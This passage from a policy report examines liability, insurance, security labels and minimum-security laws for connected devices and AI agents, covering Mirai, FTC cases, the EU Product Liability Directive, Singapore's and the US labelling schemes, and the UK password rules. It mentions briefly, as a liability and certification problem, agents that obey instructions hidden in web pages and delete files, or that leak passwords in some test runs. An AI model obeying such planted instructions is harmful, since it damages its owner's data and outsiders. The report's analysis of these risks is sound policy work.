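Donato rejected D-Link's broader arguments that the FTC had no authority over data security and had to publish standards before suing anyone. He also suggested a stronger unfairness claim, that buyers had paid for a reasonably secure device and not received one. That claim would help buyers but would not help Dyn recover anything.

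| Company | Settlement | Harm the FTC identified | Outside checks of the company's security |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRENDnet | 2013 | Nearly 700 exposed camera feeds | Every two years for 20 years |
| ASUS | 2016 | More than 12,900 storage devices accessed | Independent audits for 20 years |
| D-Link | 2019 | Risk to customers, no named incident | Every two years for 10 years |

All three companies had to run a comprehensive security programme. According to the FTC's announcement, D-Link's duties included testing products before release, updating their software automatically and accepting reports of flaws from outside researchers. A senior manager must also certify every year that the company is complying, according to the FTC's advice to other businesses about the case.

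The FTC announced no payments to customers in any of these settlements. TRENDnet and ASUS risked a civil penalty of up to $16,000 only for each later violation of their settlement orders. A company's first lapse therefore led mainly to legal fees, some bad publicity and spending on a security programme that it arguably should have had already.

These cases also reached only sellers with a business in the United States. D-Link's Taiwanese parent company dropped out of the lawsuit by agreement. According to the Cause of Action Institute, whose lawyers defended D-Link, the parent had asked for dismissal, arguing that the court had no jurisdiction. None of the four makers whose devices had the most Mirai infections in Rodríguez and colleagues' study was a defendant in these cases.

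States can bring similar lawsuits. The Nebraska Attorney General's *Attorney General Hilgers Sues Lorex for Selling Cameras* announces a case against Lorex, a camera seller once owned by Dahua, one of the manufacturers on Mirai's password list. The state accuses Lorex of deceiving customers about security flaws. It would be harder to sue a seller of no-name television boxes for this kind of deception if the seller promises free films and says nothing about security.

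### Did any Mirai victim get money from a maker?

No Mirai victim is known to have recovered money from a device maker. Four days after the attack on Dyn, Roberts (2016), in *Device Makers Face Legal Trouble Over Internet of Things Attack*, asked former cybercrime prosecutor Michael Zweiback who might sue. Zweiback expected lawsuits and investigations by the FTC and state attorneys general. Camera owners would struggle because US courts require a concrete injury, and owners whose cameras still worked had suffered little harm. Dyn had a better claim because it bore the costs of the attack directly, but it did not tell Roberts whether it would sue.

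Xiongmai itself threatened legal action but never took it, Krebs on Security (2018) reported. In court, it could have repeated its public complaint that customers kept the default passwords. But the security firm Flashpoint found that changing the password in the web panel did not change the separate, fixed passwords for Telnet, so a device could still be infected after its owner changed the default password.

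Fichtner and Strader (2022), in *Will Products Liability Litigation Help Protect IoT Users from Cyber-Physical Attacks?*, searched US case law for product liability rulings on devices that a hacker could physically control. They found two cases, both about cars and both dismissed. In the first, against Toyota and other carmakers, no plaintiff's car had been hacked. In the second, two researchers had taken control of a journalist's Jeep in a demonstration, but that was the only known case among 1.2 million vehicles, and the owners could not show that their cars had lost value. The search covered physical control rather than DDoS attacks and would miss private settlements, so it supports the answer on Mirai but does not prove it.

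A court ordered Paras Jha, who co-wrote Mirai, to pay $8.6 million for attacks on Rutgers University, where he had been a student (Krebs on Security, 2018). Jha was 22, and at $1,000 a month he would need more than 700 years to pay, which shows why victims would rather sue a manufacturer.

Such a lawsuit faces serious legal obstacles, however. Butler (2017), in *Products Liability and the Internet of (Insecure) Things*, names three in US law:

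- Under the economic loss doctrine, courts refuse compensation for lost business and similar financial harm from defective software.
- It is hard to decide what counts as a design defect in complicated software.
- A criminal, rather than the maker, directly causes the damage.

Fichtner and Strader add that the maker can blame an owner who ignored an update, and that licence terms often waive most damages. However, third parties have not agreed to those terms.

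Nash (2023), in *Smart Device Manufacturer Liability and Redress for Third-Party Cyberattack Victims*, looks to British and Irish law for a way around these obstacles. Courts in both countries seldom hold one party liable for failing to stop another from doing harm. One exception covers a party with special control over the source of the danger. Ireland's Supreme Court considered this exception after University College Cork sued the operator of two dams over a flood. The judges asked whether the burden of a duty to act would be reasonable compared with its benefits, and whether they could define the duty precisely enough. Nash argues that a duty on device makers to repair publicly known flaws would meet both tests, because only the maker can change the device's software.

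Even if a court agreed, the victim of a DDoS attack would have suffered no damage to property. Nash accepts that lost profits are not recoverable but sees a possible claim for direct costs, such as extra bandwidth and emergency help. Nash cites estimates of $120,000 to $218,000 in direct costs per attack on a small or medium-sized business, compared with $7,000 to $84,000 in lost profit per hour. If a court allowed the claim for direct costs, most of the loss from a one-hour attack would be recoverable. Nash's argument is careful, but no court has had to accept it.

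There is therefore little evidence that liability changed device security. D-Link's settlement required it to make useful changes, but three years after the TRENDnet case, manufacturers were still selling the devices that Mirai infected. Fichtner and Strader point out that successful lawsuits made cars and clothing safer in earlier decades, so the problem seems to be that people harmed by insecure devices don't win their lawsuits, rather than that makers ignore liability. Comparing security flaws at ASUS and D-Link before and after their settlements, with similar companies as a control group, would provide much better evidence than the timing of these events.

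### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive removes several of these obstacles. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally cannot sue a private company under the directive itself.

The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. A victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The maker remains liable even if a hacker exploited the defect. It can also be liable for failing to supply a security update, but not for the owner's failure to install one.

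Only people can claim, not companies. They can claim for:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destroyed or corrupted data, unless they use the data for work

The burden of proof starts with the victim but can shift. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to hand over relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the maker refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, when the victim shows that this is likely. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

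If the maker is outside the EU, the victim can claim compensation from the importer or the maker's authorised representative. If there is neither, the company that stores and ships the product may be liable, and in some circumstances an online marketplace may be too. This is an improvement for someone injured by an imported device from an unknown brand.

A company hit by a DDoS attack still cannot claim under the directive, because it is not a natural person and its losses are purely financial. The revenue Sony lost in October 2016 would be excluded for both reasons. The directive therefore strengthens the claims of device owners, who already had some reason to care about safety, but not those of a botnet's usual victims.

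The withdrawn AI Liability Directive might have helped companies that sue over harm from AI a little. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for fault-based lawsuits, which companies can also bring under national law. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. But national limits on claims for purely financial loss would have remained. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

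### What an agent's owner could claim

The directive covers fewer kinds of harm from agents than its treatment of software suggests. For example, a paid email assistant sold in the EU might go wrong in one of the following ways.

| What the agent does | Claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Deletes the owner's family photos | Yes, though the loss may be small |
| Deletes a freelancer's client files | No, because the data are for work |
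| Sends the owner's money to a fraudster | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Sends the owner's private emails to a stranger | No, unless it leads to covered damage |
| Helps to take down a company's website | No |

Other laws may cover some of these cases. For example, data protection law offers a remedy for leaked personal data, and the owner may have a contract with the seller.

The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A volunteer who gives away an agent like OpenClaw would normally not be liable under it. But a company that builds the free program into a product it sells is liable for defects in the program as well as in the rest of the product. A business that sells a ready-made OpenClaw installation could therefore face claims that the volunteers would not. It is less clear whether a company is liable if it funds a free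 agent or gives away an open-weight model to attract customers.

Developers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This defence seems unlikely to help them in cases about prompt injection, which is well known even though nobody can reliably prevent it. A court would find it harder to decide how much safety the public is entitled to expect from an agent when every model fails sometimes.

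### Logs and shared responsibility

Harm caused through an AI agent could be easier to trace than harm caused through a connected camera. The cameras used in the attack on Dyn kept no useful record of it, but an agent can record what it read, which tools it used and what it sent. In a lawsuit, a court could use such a log to determine whether a planted instruction or the user's own request led to the damage.

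But companies have reasons not to keep these records. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments to NIST Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* gives the example of a hospital whose agent processes insurance claims. Detailed logs would help the hospital detect prompt injection, but they might also contain patients' health information. Logging too much can be a clear privacy violation, whereas the losses caused by a missing log are hard to attribute to anyone, so uncertain companies record too little. The centre expects small companies to cut back most. Another reason is that a log can be used as evidence against the company that kept it.

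The new directive lets a court order a maker to disclose the evidence it has, but this is only a partial answer because the maker may not have kept a log. If a cheap agent runs on its owner's computer, the only record may be on that computer, where a defrauded stranger cannot see it and an intruder could erase it.

Even with a complete log, it may be unclear who should pay. Suppose an agent obeys an instruction hidden in a web page and deletes its owner's photos. The model provider can blame the developer for giving the agent too much access, the developer can blame the model for obeying, and both can blame the user for switching off the sandbox. If courts always split the $500 equally among the three, and only the developer could prevent the harm, the developer would spend $4.77 on safety instead of $9.

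Under the directive, the maker of a defective product and the maker of a defective component are each liable for the full loss, and whoever pays can seek a share from the other. A victim can therefore sue a wealthy model provider if the developer has no money, provided that the model was defective. This gives providers a reason to check their customers before a scandal. Open-weight models weaken that protection because the provider may not know who uses the model and may be beyond the reach of a European court.

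A business that uses an agent can also be responsible for what the agent does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about a bereavement fare. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The damages were about 650 Canadian dollars, and few people would go to an ordinary court to recover that amount.

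US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court. Foreign developers would have to name a US representative to accept lawsuits on their behalf. This would partly address the difficulty of suing makers abroad, but the act would not help victims collect damages from a developer with no assets.

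### Insurance for agents

Insurance can pay damages that a judgment-proof company could not. Insurers also have a reason to charge careless developers more, although insurance encourages carelessness if the premium doesn't depend on safety. Insurers are both limiting and experimenting with cover for agents. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI, written by the data company Verisk, to their general liability policies. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering cover through the Lloyd's market for losses from AI systems that perform worse than expected. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance for agents with a safety certificate.

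A business that relies on an agent for customer service has some reason to buy such a policy. The developer of a free agent has much less reason, because it has few assets to protect and victims seldom sue. Governments could require insurance, as most do for cars, but in the first table this would only move a developer from the last row to the row above it. If victims sued over one breach in twenty, the developer's safety spending would rise from nothing to $1.24, still far below $9.

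## Security labels and certification

Security labels give buyers something to look for before they pay, whereas a victim can sue a maker only after the damage is done. Singapore has run a labelling scheme for connected devices since 2020, and the United States has been trying to start one since 2023. Labels can help careful makers stay in the market, but they give buyers little reason to pay for security that protects strangers. Labelling AI agents is harder still, because an agent can change soon after someone has tested it.

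### What a label is worth

In the lemons example, the secure product ($34 to make, worth $40 to buyers) left the market because buyers could not tell it from the insecure one ($20 to make, worth $22). A reliable label can bring it back if the label is cheap enough. If competition pushes both prices down to cost, buyers gain $2 from the insecure product and $6, minus the cost of labelling, from the secure one. They will choose the labelled product only if labelling adds less than $4 to its price.

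Much of the cost of getting a security label is the same however many units the maker sells. If testing costs $30,000 (an invented figure), that adds $4 per unit for a maker that sells 7,500 units and 3 cents for one that sells a million. Some careful small makers will go without a label, so buyers cannot assume that every unlabelled product is insecure.

Supporters often compare security labels to energy labels. Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's information security agency, did so at the launch of an international labelling initiative, according to Hiverlab's *Singapore, 10 Nations Launch Global IOT Smart Device Cybersecurity Label*. But an efficient refrigerator lowers its buyer's electricity bill, whereas a camera that can't join a botnet mostly saves money for companies that botnets attack, such as Sony.

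### Who checks the product

The cheapest basis for a label is the maker's own declaration that the product meets the rules. Makers have little to deter them from false declarations unless someone checks the claims and punishes offenders. A laboratory test is harder to fake but covers only one version of the product at one time. Under continuing supervision, someone keeps testing labelled products after they go on sale and withdraws the label from those that fail.

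Singapore's scheme has four levels. Level 1 covers basics such as unique default passwords and software updates, and Level 2 adds requirements for how the maker designs the product. Under the scheme's original rules, makers could reach both levels by declaring that they complied and supplying evidence. Level 3 also requires a laboratory to examine the software, and at Level 4 the laboratory tries to break into the product as well.

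The US Cyber Trust Mark has a single level. Under a 2024 order from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), an accredited laboratory tests the product, and the maker then applies to a label administrator, an organisation that the FCC has authorised to grant the mark. The order also provides for audits and checks on products already on sale.

Both schemes are mostly voluntary, which limits the penalties. Taylor Roberts notes in *Comparative Analysis of National and Regional Product Cybersecurity Frameworks* that a maker who breaks the rules of the American, Singaporean or Japanese label simply loses the label or doesn't get it. This penalty matters to a maker only if buyers care about the label.

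### Will buyers pay more?

Johnson, Blythe, Manning and Wong tested this in a 2020 study, *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay*. They used a discrete choice experiment, in which participants choose between imaginary products that differ in price, functions and label. Researchers can then work out what a label is worth. If adding the label wins over as many people as cutting the price by $30, participants value it at $30. (That amount is only an illustration.)

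Participants were more likely to choose a device with a label than one without, unless the label implied weak security. They generally paid most for premium functions, but for two of the labels they would pay as much for security as for functions.

Emami-Naeini and colleagues surveyed 1,371 people in 2021 about individual facts a security label might show. Participants mostly recognised which facts meant more risk, but even so they did not always prefer the safer device, sometimes because they expected it to be less convenient.

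Neither study required anyone to buy a device, so participants may have overstated what they would pay. In 2023, Emami-Naeini and colleagues addressed this problem in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, a study of 180 people. They tied participants' answers to real financial consequences, so overstating what a device was worth could cost them money. An experiment also draws attention to the label, which a shopper might never notice among the screen sizes and discounts.

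Participants still paid a significant premium for better security and privacy. They paid most for cloud storage that did not identify them, which protected their own privacy. They paid least for a login that needed more than a password, mainly because they found it inconvenient. Such a login can also keep a device out of a botnet. This ranking fits the economic argument fairly well, although the study did not set out to compare harm to owners with harm to strangers.

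Results from an online study may not hold for purchases in a shop. In *U.S. Cyber Trust Mark*, an interview with the organisation that runs the American programme, Collins (2026) tells manufacturers that Americans will pay more for stronger protection. The claim rests on a consumer review website, and the programme has a reason to make it because it needs manufacturers to sign up. Sales of similar cameras before and after one of them gained a label would be much better evidence.

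### Singapore's scheme

Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, reports in its factsheet *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers* that 870 products had earned the country's label by mid-February 2026. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's public register, *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT*, had 516 entries around the same time. Expired labels may explain part of the difference. A TP-Link router labelled that February, for example, keeps its label for three years, and according to Roberts, a label is valid only while the maker supports the product.

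The total of 870 combines all four levels, so it does not show how many makers went beyond a declaration. The register lists each product's level, and a count by level would show whether makers compete for the top level or settle for the cheapest label.

Singapore's labelling scheme is voluntary except for home routers. Every router sold there must already meet Level 1, and the requirement rises to Level 2 by the end of 2027. One of the ministry's reasons is that attackers could use hijacked routers against other systems. It is sensible not to rely on buyers to choose secure routers. But if Level 2 still depends on the maker's declaration, those declarations will need to be checked well.

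Foreign recognition makes a security label more valuable to a device maker. Singapore has recognition agreements with Finland, Germany, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Japan, according to the Chinese research institute CAICT. The agreement with Japan took effect on 1 June 2026, and Digital Watch's *Singapore and Japan launch mutual recognition of IoT cybersecurity labels* reports that each country now recognises the other's labels. If recognition doubles the number of units a maker can label after one test, it halves the testing cost per unit. The European Commission's *Joint Statement on the Global Cybersecurity Labelling Initiative (GCLI)* (2026) lists 11 countries, including Singapore but not the United States, that are working with the Commission on a common approach.

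It is unclear whether any of this has reduced infections. Singapore has a well-established label, but the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore detected 284,300 infected systems in 2025, up 142% from the year before, according to its *CSA’s Initiatives to Strengthen Singapore's Cyber Defences Amid an AI-Driven Threat Landscape*. The agency attributes part of the rise to better detection, and the count may also include many devices that never had a label. In one international operation in 2025, investigators found more than 2,700 infected devices in Singapore, including routers, but the ministry's factsheet does not break them down by label.

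According to Cybersecurity Magazine, Singapore judges the scheme by the number of labelled products, whether products move to higher levels, and how many consumers know about the label. None of these measures infections. Researchers could try to measure them by combining the register with the method that Rodríguez and colleagues used to identify infected devices. Dividing the number of infected routers of each model by the number sold would show whether Level 2 models are infected less often than Level 1 models.

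### The US Cyber Trust Mark

No product carried the Cyber Trust Mark in early December 2026, more than three years after the Biden administration announced it. *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the required security features and the tests for them are still unsettled.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Biden administration announces the programme |
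| March 2024 | FCC adopts the main order |
| August 2024 | Rules take effect |
| June 2025 | Work stops over the lead administrator's links to China |
| August 2025 | CTIA Certification, another administrator, withdraws |
| December 2025 | UL Solutions withdraws as lead administrator |
| April 2026 | FCC appoints the ioXt Alliance in its place |
| August 2026 | FCC conditionally approves two more administrators |
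| October 2026 | FCC asks for comments on the label's design and supervision |

UL Solutions, a large American testing company, was supposed to lead the development of standards and tests. FCC Chairman Brendan Carr objected to its ties to China, including a joint venture with a Chinese firm, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Seeking More Cyber Trust Mark Administrators* (2026). UL resigned in a letter of 19 December 2025. A later FCC notice cites both the letter and CTIA Certification's departure.

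The replacement, ioXt, is a non-profit that certifies connected devices. FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026) states that ioXt will receive no government money. The administrators must share the costs of running the programme and will presumably recover them from manufacturers. In August the number of administrators grew again through approvals announced in FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators* (2026).

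Commissioner Olivia Trusty now leads the rollout. DiMolfetta (2026) published *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year* in late October, and Collins gives the FCC's forecast as late 2027. Geller (2026) reports in *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program* that the commission is also asking what should happen when an administrator withdraws, which had happened twice by then.

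The current proposals deal mostly with supervision. A committee of interested parties recommended renewing each certificate every five years, but FCC staff prefer three because threats change quickly. *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026) reports that baby monitors, home cameras and children's products may face extra checks after they go on sale. A failure in these products would mostly hurt the household that owns them, whereas Singapore is strictest with routers, partly because they can be used to attack others.

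Makers also have a legal reason to hesitate, since applying for the label may expose them to more lawsuits than saying nothing about security. The FCC gives participants no protection from lawsuits, and a label amounts to a public statement about security, the kind at issue in the surviving claims against D-Link.

### When the wrong sellers want the seal

A certificate can be a bad sign. An established company with a good reputation gains little from one, while a dubious company may gain a lot. If the certifier accepts nearly everyone who pays, dubious companies will be overrepresented among its customers.

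Benjamin Edelman found this pattern among websites in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009). TRUSTe sold websites a seal that was supposed to show they handled personal information responsibly. Edelman compared sites with and without the seal, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service whose computers automatically visited websites, downloaded programs to check for spyware, and signed up with new email addresses to see how much junk mail arrived.

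By these ratings, 5.4% of sites with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other sites. The difference remained when Edelman compared only complicated commercial sites, which may have been more likely both to have a seal and to cause problems.

These percentages imply that an untrustworthy site was about 2.2 times as likely to have the seal as a trustworthy one:

(5.4/94.6) ÷ (2.5/97.5) ≈ 2.2.

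Strict entry rules can reverse the result. Suppose the same mix of sites applies to a stricter certifier, which rejects 90% of the untrustworthy applicants and mistakenly rejects 5% of the trustworthy ones. Of every 1,000 applicants, 54 are untrustworthy. The certifier approves about 5 of those and about 899 of the other 946, so only 0.6% of certified sites are untrustworthy. A certifier that never rejects a trustworthy site has to reject about 55% of the untrustworthy ones to bring the rate down to 2.5%, the rate among sites with no seal.

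Edelman's data included a stricter competitor, the Better Business Bureau's online seal, whose holders were slightly more trustworthy than average. The problem therefore seems to be lax certification rather than certification itself. Charging a fee isn't enough to solve it, because bad sellers may be the most willing to pay, so certification has to include a test that bad products usually fail.

By this standard, a laboratory test is more convincing than a maker's declaration, but the test has to cover the right part of the product. Bondu, the toy company discussed earlier, displayed two certifications while anyone with a Google account could open its administration console. Sellers such as the merchants behind Kimwolf's television boxes could also easily counterfeit a label, a problem the FCC is trying to address.

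### Certificates for agents

The Cyber Trust Mark will not cover most AI agents. Under the FCC's rules, a device must use radio signals and have a sensor or a moving part, so an email assistant does not qualify. A talking toy probably does, along with the maker's app and servers, but the rules exclude outside components that the manufacturer does not control. That exclusion may apply to an AI model rented from another company. If so, the mark could cover a flaw like Bondu's open console but not what the toy tells a child.

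Work on standards for agents is at an earlier stage. In January 2026, a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose standards American companies often adopt voluntarily, asked the public for information about agent security. Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) responded for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*. They argued that because the same input can produce different behaviour, nobody can test an agent exhaustively, and it is hard to confirm that a repair has worked.

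A private certification scheme for AI agents is already in use. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also arranges insurance for agents, introduced the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. The standard covers areas such as security, safety and reliability. A certificate lasts a year, and the agent must undergo technical tests every quarter to keep it.

Combining certificates with insurance is a clever answer to the problem Edelman describes, because an insurer has to pay claims, whereas TRUSTe lost nothing directly when a site it had certified misbehaved. But insurers pay only when someone makes a successful claim, and strangers harmed by an agent seldom do. An insurer therefore has much more reason to look for failures that would lead customers to sue than for an agent that quietly sends fraud to people who will never identify it.

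### When the model changes

A camera can run the same software for years, but an agent's developer may switch models every month, and a provider may update a model without changing its name. Suppose, as a guess, that each monthly change has a 2% chance of introducing a serious flaw that nobody notices until the next test.

| Time since the last test | Chance that no serious flaw has appeared |
|---|---|
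| 3 months (AIUC-1) | 94% |
| 1 year | 78% |
| 3 years (FCC staff's proposal) | 48% |
| 5 years (committee's proposal) | 30% |

The FCC designed its timetable for devices, and on these assumptions it would be nearly useless for agents. One alternative is to certify a single fixed version, including its model, instructions, tools and permissions. This would make it clear what the certificate covers, but it would discourage improvements and give attackers time to study an unchanging version. A more practical rule might require the developer to run automatic tests after every change and to let the certifier test the live product without warning.

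The certificate should at least identify the model. Roberts notes that the Cyber Trust Mark requires a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product's software. A similar list for an agent would name the model, its version and the company that runs it. This would make it harder for a developer to secretly switch to a cheaper model, though a buyer would still have to trust the list.

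### How many runs a test needs

An agent that behaves differently from run to run can pass a test by luck. If it reveals a password in 1% of attempts, it has a 37% chance of passing 100 attempts in a row. The next table shows how many attempts in a row an agent must pass before a tester can rule out a given failure rate with 95% confidence. The costs are based on two figures from the model tests, 3 cents for an average task with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and $12 for a long job with Claude Fable 5.2.

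| Failure rate to rule out | Attempts without a failure | Cost at 3 cents each | Cost at $12 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $9 | $3,588 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $90 | $35,940 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $899 | $359,472 |

The model charges for testing a cheap agent repeatedly are therefore affordable, but writing realistic tests and checking the results would cost much more. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and resemble real use. An attacker who finds one email that works will send it again, so a good test also needs people who keep changing their attacks.

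Developers could also retake the test until they pass. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 299 attempts in the test. If it takes the test ten times, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once, and with a cheap model the ten tests cost about $90. Certifiers should therefore record every test, including the failed ones, and developers should not be able to shop around for a certifier that doesn't.

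### What a useful certificate would measure

A tester can check some important features of an agent without statistics, such as whether the sandbox is on by default, whether the program encrypts stored passwords, and whether it installs security fixes automatically. OpenClaw 2.0 would have failed the first two checks. Device labels already cover very similar features, and the test results stay valid until the developer releases new software.

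Hayum and colleagues stress that the risk depends on how the model is used. Two agents built on the same model can differ greatly, depending on what information they read, what they can change, and whether a person approves irreversible actions. A certificate for the model alone would not cover these differences. A certificate for the agent should list the permissions the agent had when it passed, because an assistant that is safe when it can only draft emails may not be safe with access to a bank account.

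The test should also report harm to owners and harm to outsiders separately, because a single score could hide failures that hurt only outsiders. Buyers would probably pay less attention to the outsider score, so publishing it would not by itself give developers much reason to improve it.

The people at risk from an agent could get around this problem by checking its certificate themselves, which was less practical for cameras. A website could block or restrict agents without a valid certificate. If enough websites did this, uncertified agents would be less useful, and owners would have a reason of their own to choose certified ones.

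That would require a reliable way for an agent to prove what it is. Hayum and colleagues point out that Google's protocol for communication between agents secures the connection but doesn't reveal who built the other agent or which model it runs. They recommend open standards for verifying agents' identities. But an attacker could still control a verified agent, and criminals could instruct their own agents to pose as human visitors. The check would put pressure on developers who want websites to accept their agents, but it would do much less against people who build agents to break into websites.

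## Bans on default passwords and other minimum security laws

A minimum security law bans the sale of products that lack required security features, such as a unique password for each unit. It doesn't rely on victims to sue, as liability does, or on buyers to care about security, as labels do. The UK has had such a law since April 2024. Well-known brands seem to comply fairly well, but products sold through online marketplaces comply less well, and the regulator has published no penalties. The EU's much broader Cyber Resilience Act will apply to many AI agents from December 2027, though probably not to those that people use only through a website.

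### How a minimum answers both failures

In the first section's example, a maker who bears 4% of the harm spends $1 a unit on safety. If it spent $9, it would have to charge $8 more than its rivals. A law that requires every maker to spend $9 removes this disadvantage, because all their prices rise together. Expected harm falls from $50 to $10 a unit, so society as a whole gains $32 a unit after paying the extra $8.

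The same law helps in the lemons example. Once nobody can sell the insecure product, buyers know that every product on sale is worth $40, and the careful maker can charge $34 without having to prove that its product is secure.

Many shoppers already act as if someone had checked the products. The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), the UK's product regulator, surveys shoppers regularly, and its *Delivery Report 2025/26* reports that 71% agreed that regulation makes products sold in the UK generally safe. In a separate study of online marketplaces, people chose mainly by price, convenience and reviews, and many assumed that the products were safe.

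However, a law has to specify features that an inspector can check for, because it can't just order makers to spend $9 wisely. Attackers may find a way around those features. A maker who ignores the law can also undercut rivals who obey it.

### The UK's three duties

The UK Government's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Regulations 2023* came into force on 29 April 2024. They give makers of consumer connected devices three duties:

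1. **Passwords.** Each unit must have its own password, or the user must set one. The maker can't use a simple sequence such as "password1" and "password2", or base the password on the serial number without properly encrypting it.
2. **Reports of flaws.** The maker must publish a contact for reporting security flaws and state when the person reporting will get an acknowledgement and progress updates. This is a basic vulnerability disclosure policy.
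3. **Updates.** The maker must publish the minimum period, with an end date, for which it will supply security updates. It can't shorten the period later.

The second duty doesn't require the maker to fix anything. The third sets no minimum period for updates, so a maker could promise them for only a month. It also applies only to hardware and software that can receive updates, so the maker of a camera that can't be updated doesn't have to publish anything under it.

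Makers certify their own products. Each product must come with a statement of compliance, which can be digital, and the maker must keep a copy for at least ten years. Under an amendment, a product with a current Singapore security label of any level, or Japan's basic label, also counts as meeting all three duties.

Importers and retailers also have duties, which matters when the manufacturer is abroad. The UK Government's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022* allows fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, plus up to £20,000 a day if the breach continues after the payment deadline. According to OPSS's *Consumer connectable product security regulations* (2024), the regulator can also stop sales or order a recall.

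### California, Australia and the EU's radio rules

California's older law has required connected devices sold there to have "reasonable" security features since January 2020. A device that accepts logins from outside the home network meets the login requirement if each unit has its own password or the owner must create a new login before first use. Only government lawyers, such as the state's attorney general, can enforce the law, so it gave victims of botnets no new right to sue.

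Australia copied the UK's approach. Its rules cover most smart devices that are intended for household use and made on or after 4 March 2026, but not computers, smartphones or tablets. Shops can still sell stock made before that date. The UK law, by contrast, covered goods already in warehouses, and manufacturers warned that they might have to scrap some of them.

The EU added security requirements to its rules for radio equipment in August 2025. Internet-connected radio equipment, which includes anything with Wi-Fi, must not harm networks or misuse their resources. This requirement is unusual because it deals directly with harm to people other than the device's owner. Devices that handle personal data must also protect privacy, and those that handle payments must guard against fraud. The Cyber Resilience Act will replace these requirements in December 2027.

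### What makers did before the UK law began

*Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study for the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), examined manufacturers between November 2023 and April 2024. The researchers identified 394 and tried to survey them by telephone, but only 33 took part. Some declined because they feared the consequences of admitting they didn't comply. The researchers therefore also looked for public evidence about 70 companies.

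| Duty | Survey of 33 makers: already met for all products | Public evidence on 70 makers |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords | 52% | 46% complied at least partly |
| Reports of flaws | 58% | About a third complied |
| Update period | 27% | No clear information for 49% |

Six of the 33 makers said the password rule was not relevant to them. Without those six, the share that already complied rises to 63%. The share across the whole market could be much lower, since companies that did not comply were less likely to answer.

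Even so, more than seven years after Mirai, many makers had not applied the most obvious remedy to all their products. Cost doesn't seem to explain this. Manufacturers and industry representatives described the requirements as generally straightforward, apart from the duty to state an update period. None of the 33 planned to ignore any of the three duties altogether.

This supports the view that makers neglected passwords because nobody rewarded them for doing better. It also partly meets Dourado's demand for a specific, cheap precaution that the market had left out. The study didn't measure the cost per unit, though, and makers complained about the cost of the paperwork. Of the 31 who described their preparations, 21 had taken legal advice and 16 had paid for outside testing or planned to. Companies were unsure which products the law covered and what the statement of compliance had to contain.

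### Eight years of disclosure policies

The longest series of compliance data is on the second duty. The IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, has the consultancy Copper Horse check every year whether makers of popular connected devices give security researchers a way to report flaws. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) reports the eighth round, which covered 491 makers.

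| Year | Makers with a disclosure policy |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% |
| 2019 | 13.3% |
| 2020 | 18.9% |
| 2021 | 21.6% |
| 2022 | 27.1% |
| 2023 | 24.0% |
| 2024 | 35.6% |
| 2025 | 40.5% |

The share jumped in 2024, when the UK law took effect, partly because a large expansion of the sample had lowered the 2023 figure. Over the longer term, growth barely changed, averaging about 4.4 percentage points a year from 2018 to 2022 and about 4.5 from 2022 to 2025. The 2022 report had predicted slightly under 40% for 2025, and the result was almost exactly what the old trend implied.

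The law may still have had an effect. The UK published a voluntary code in 2018 and passed the Act in 2022, so some makers probably prepared early, and the old trend may already include part of the law's influence. The sample is also worldwide, so many of its makers may not sell in the UK, while others face rules in several countries. In 2025, 35 makers left the sample and 68 joined. Only 16 of the newcomers (24%) had a policy, compared with 43% of the 423 makers that stayed.

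A stricter measure suggests the law had more effect. Panesar and colleagues also counted makers whose policies state when someone who reports a flaw can expect a reply, as the UK law requires. Their share more than doubled in 2024, then rose from 97 of 458 makers to 136 of 491 in 2025. Some new policies name the UK law. A proper test of the law's effect would compare makers that sell in the UK with similar makers that don't, before and after April 2024.

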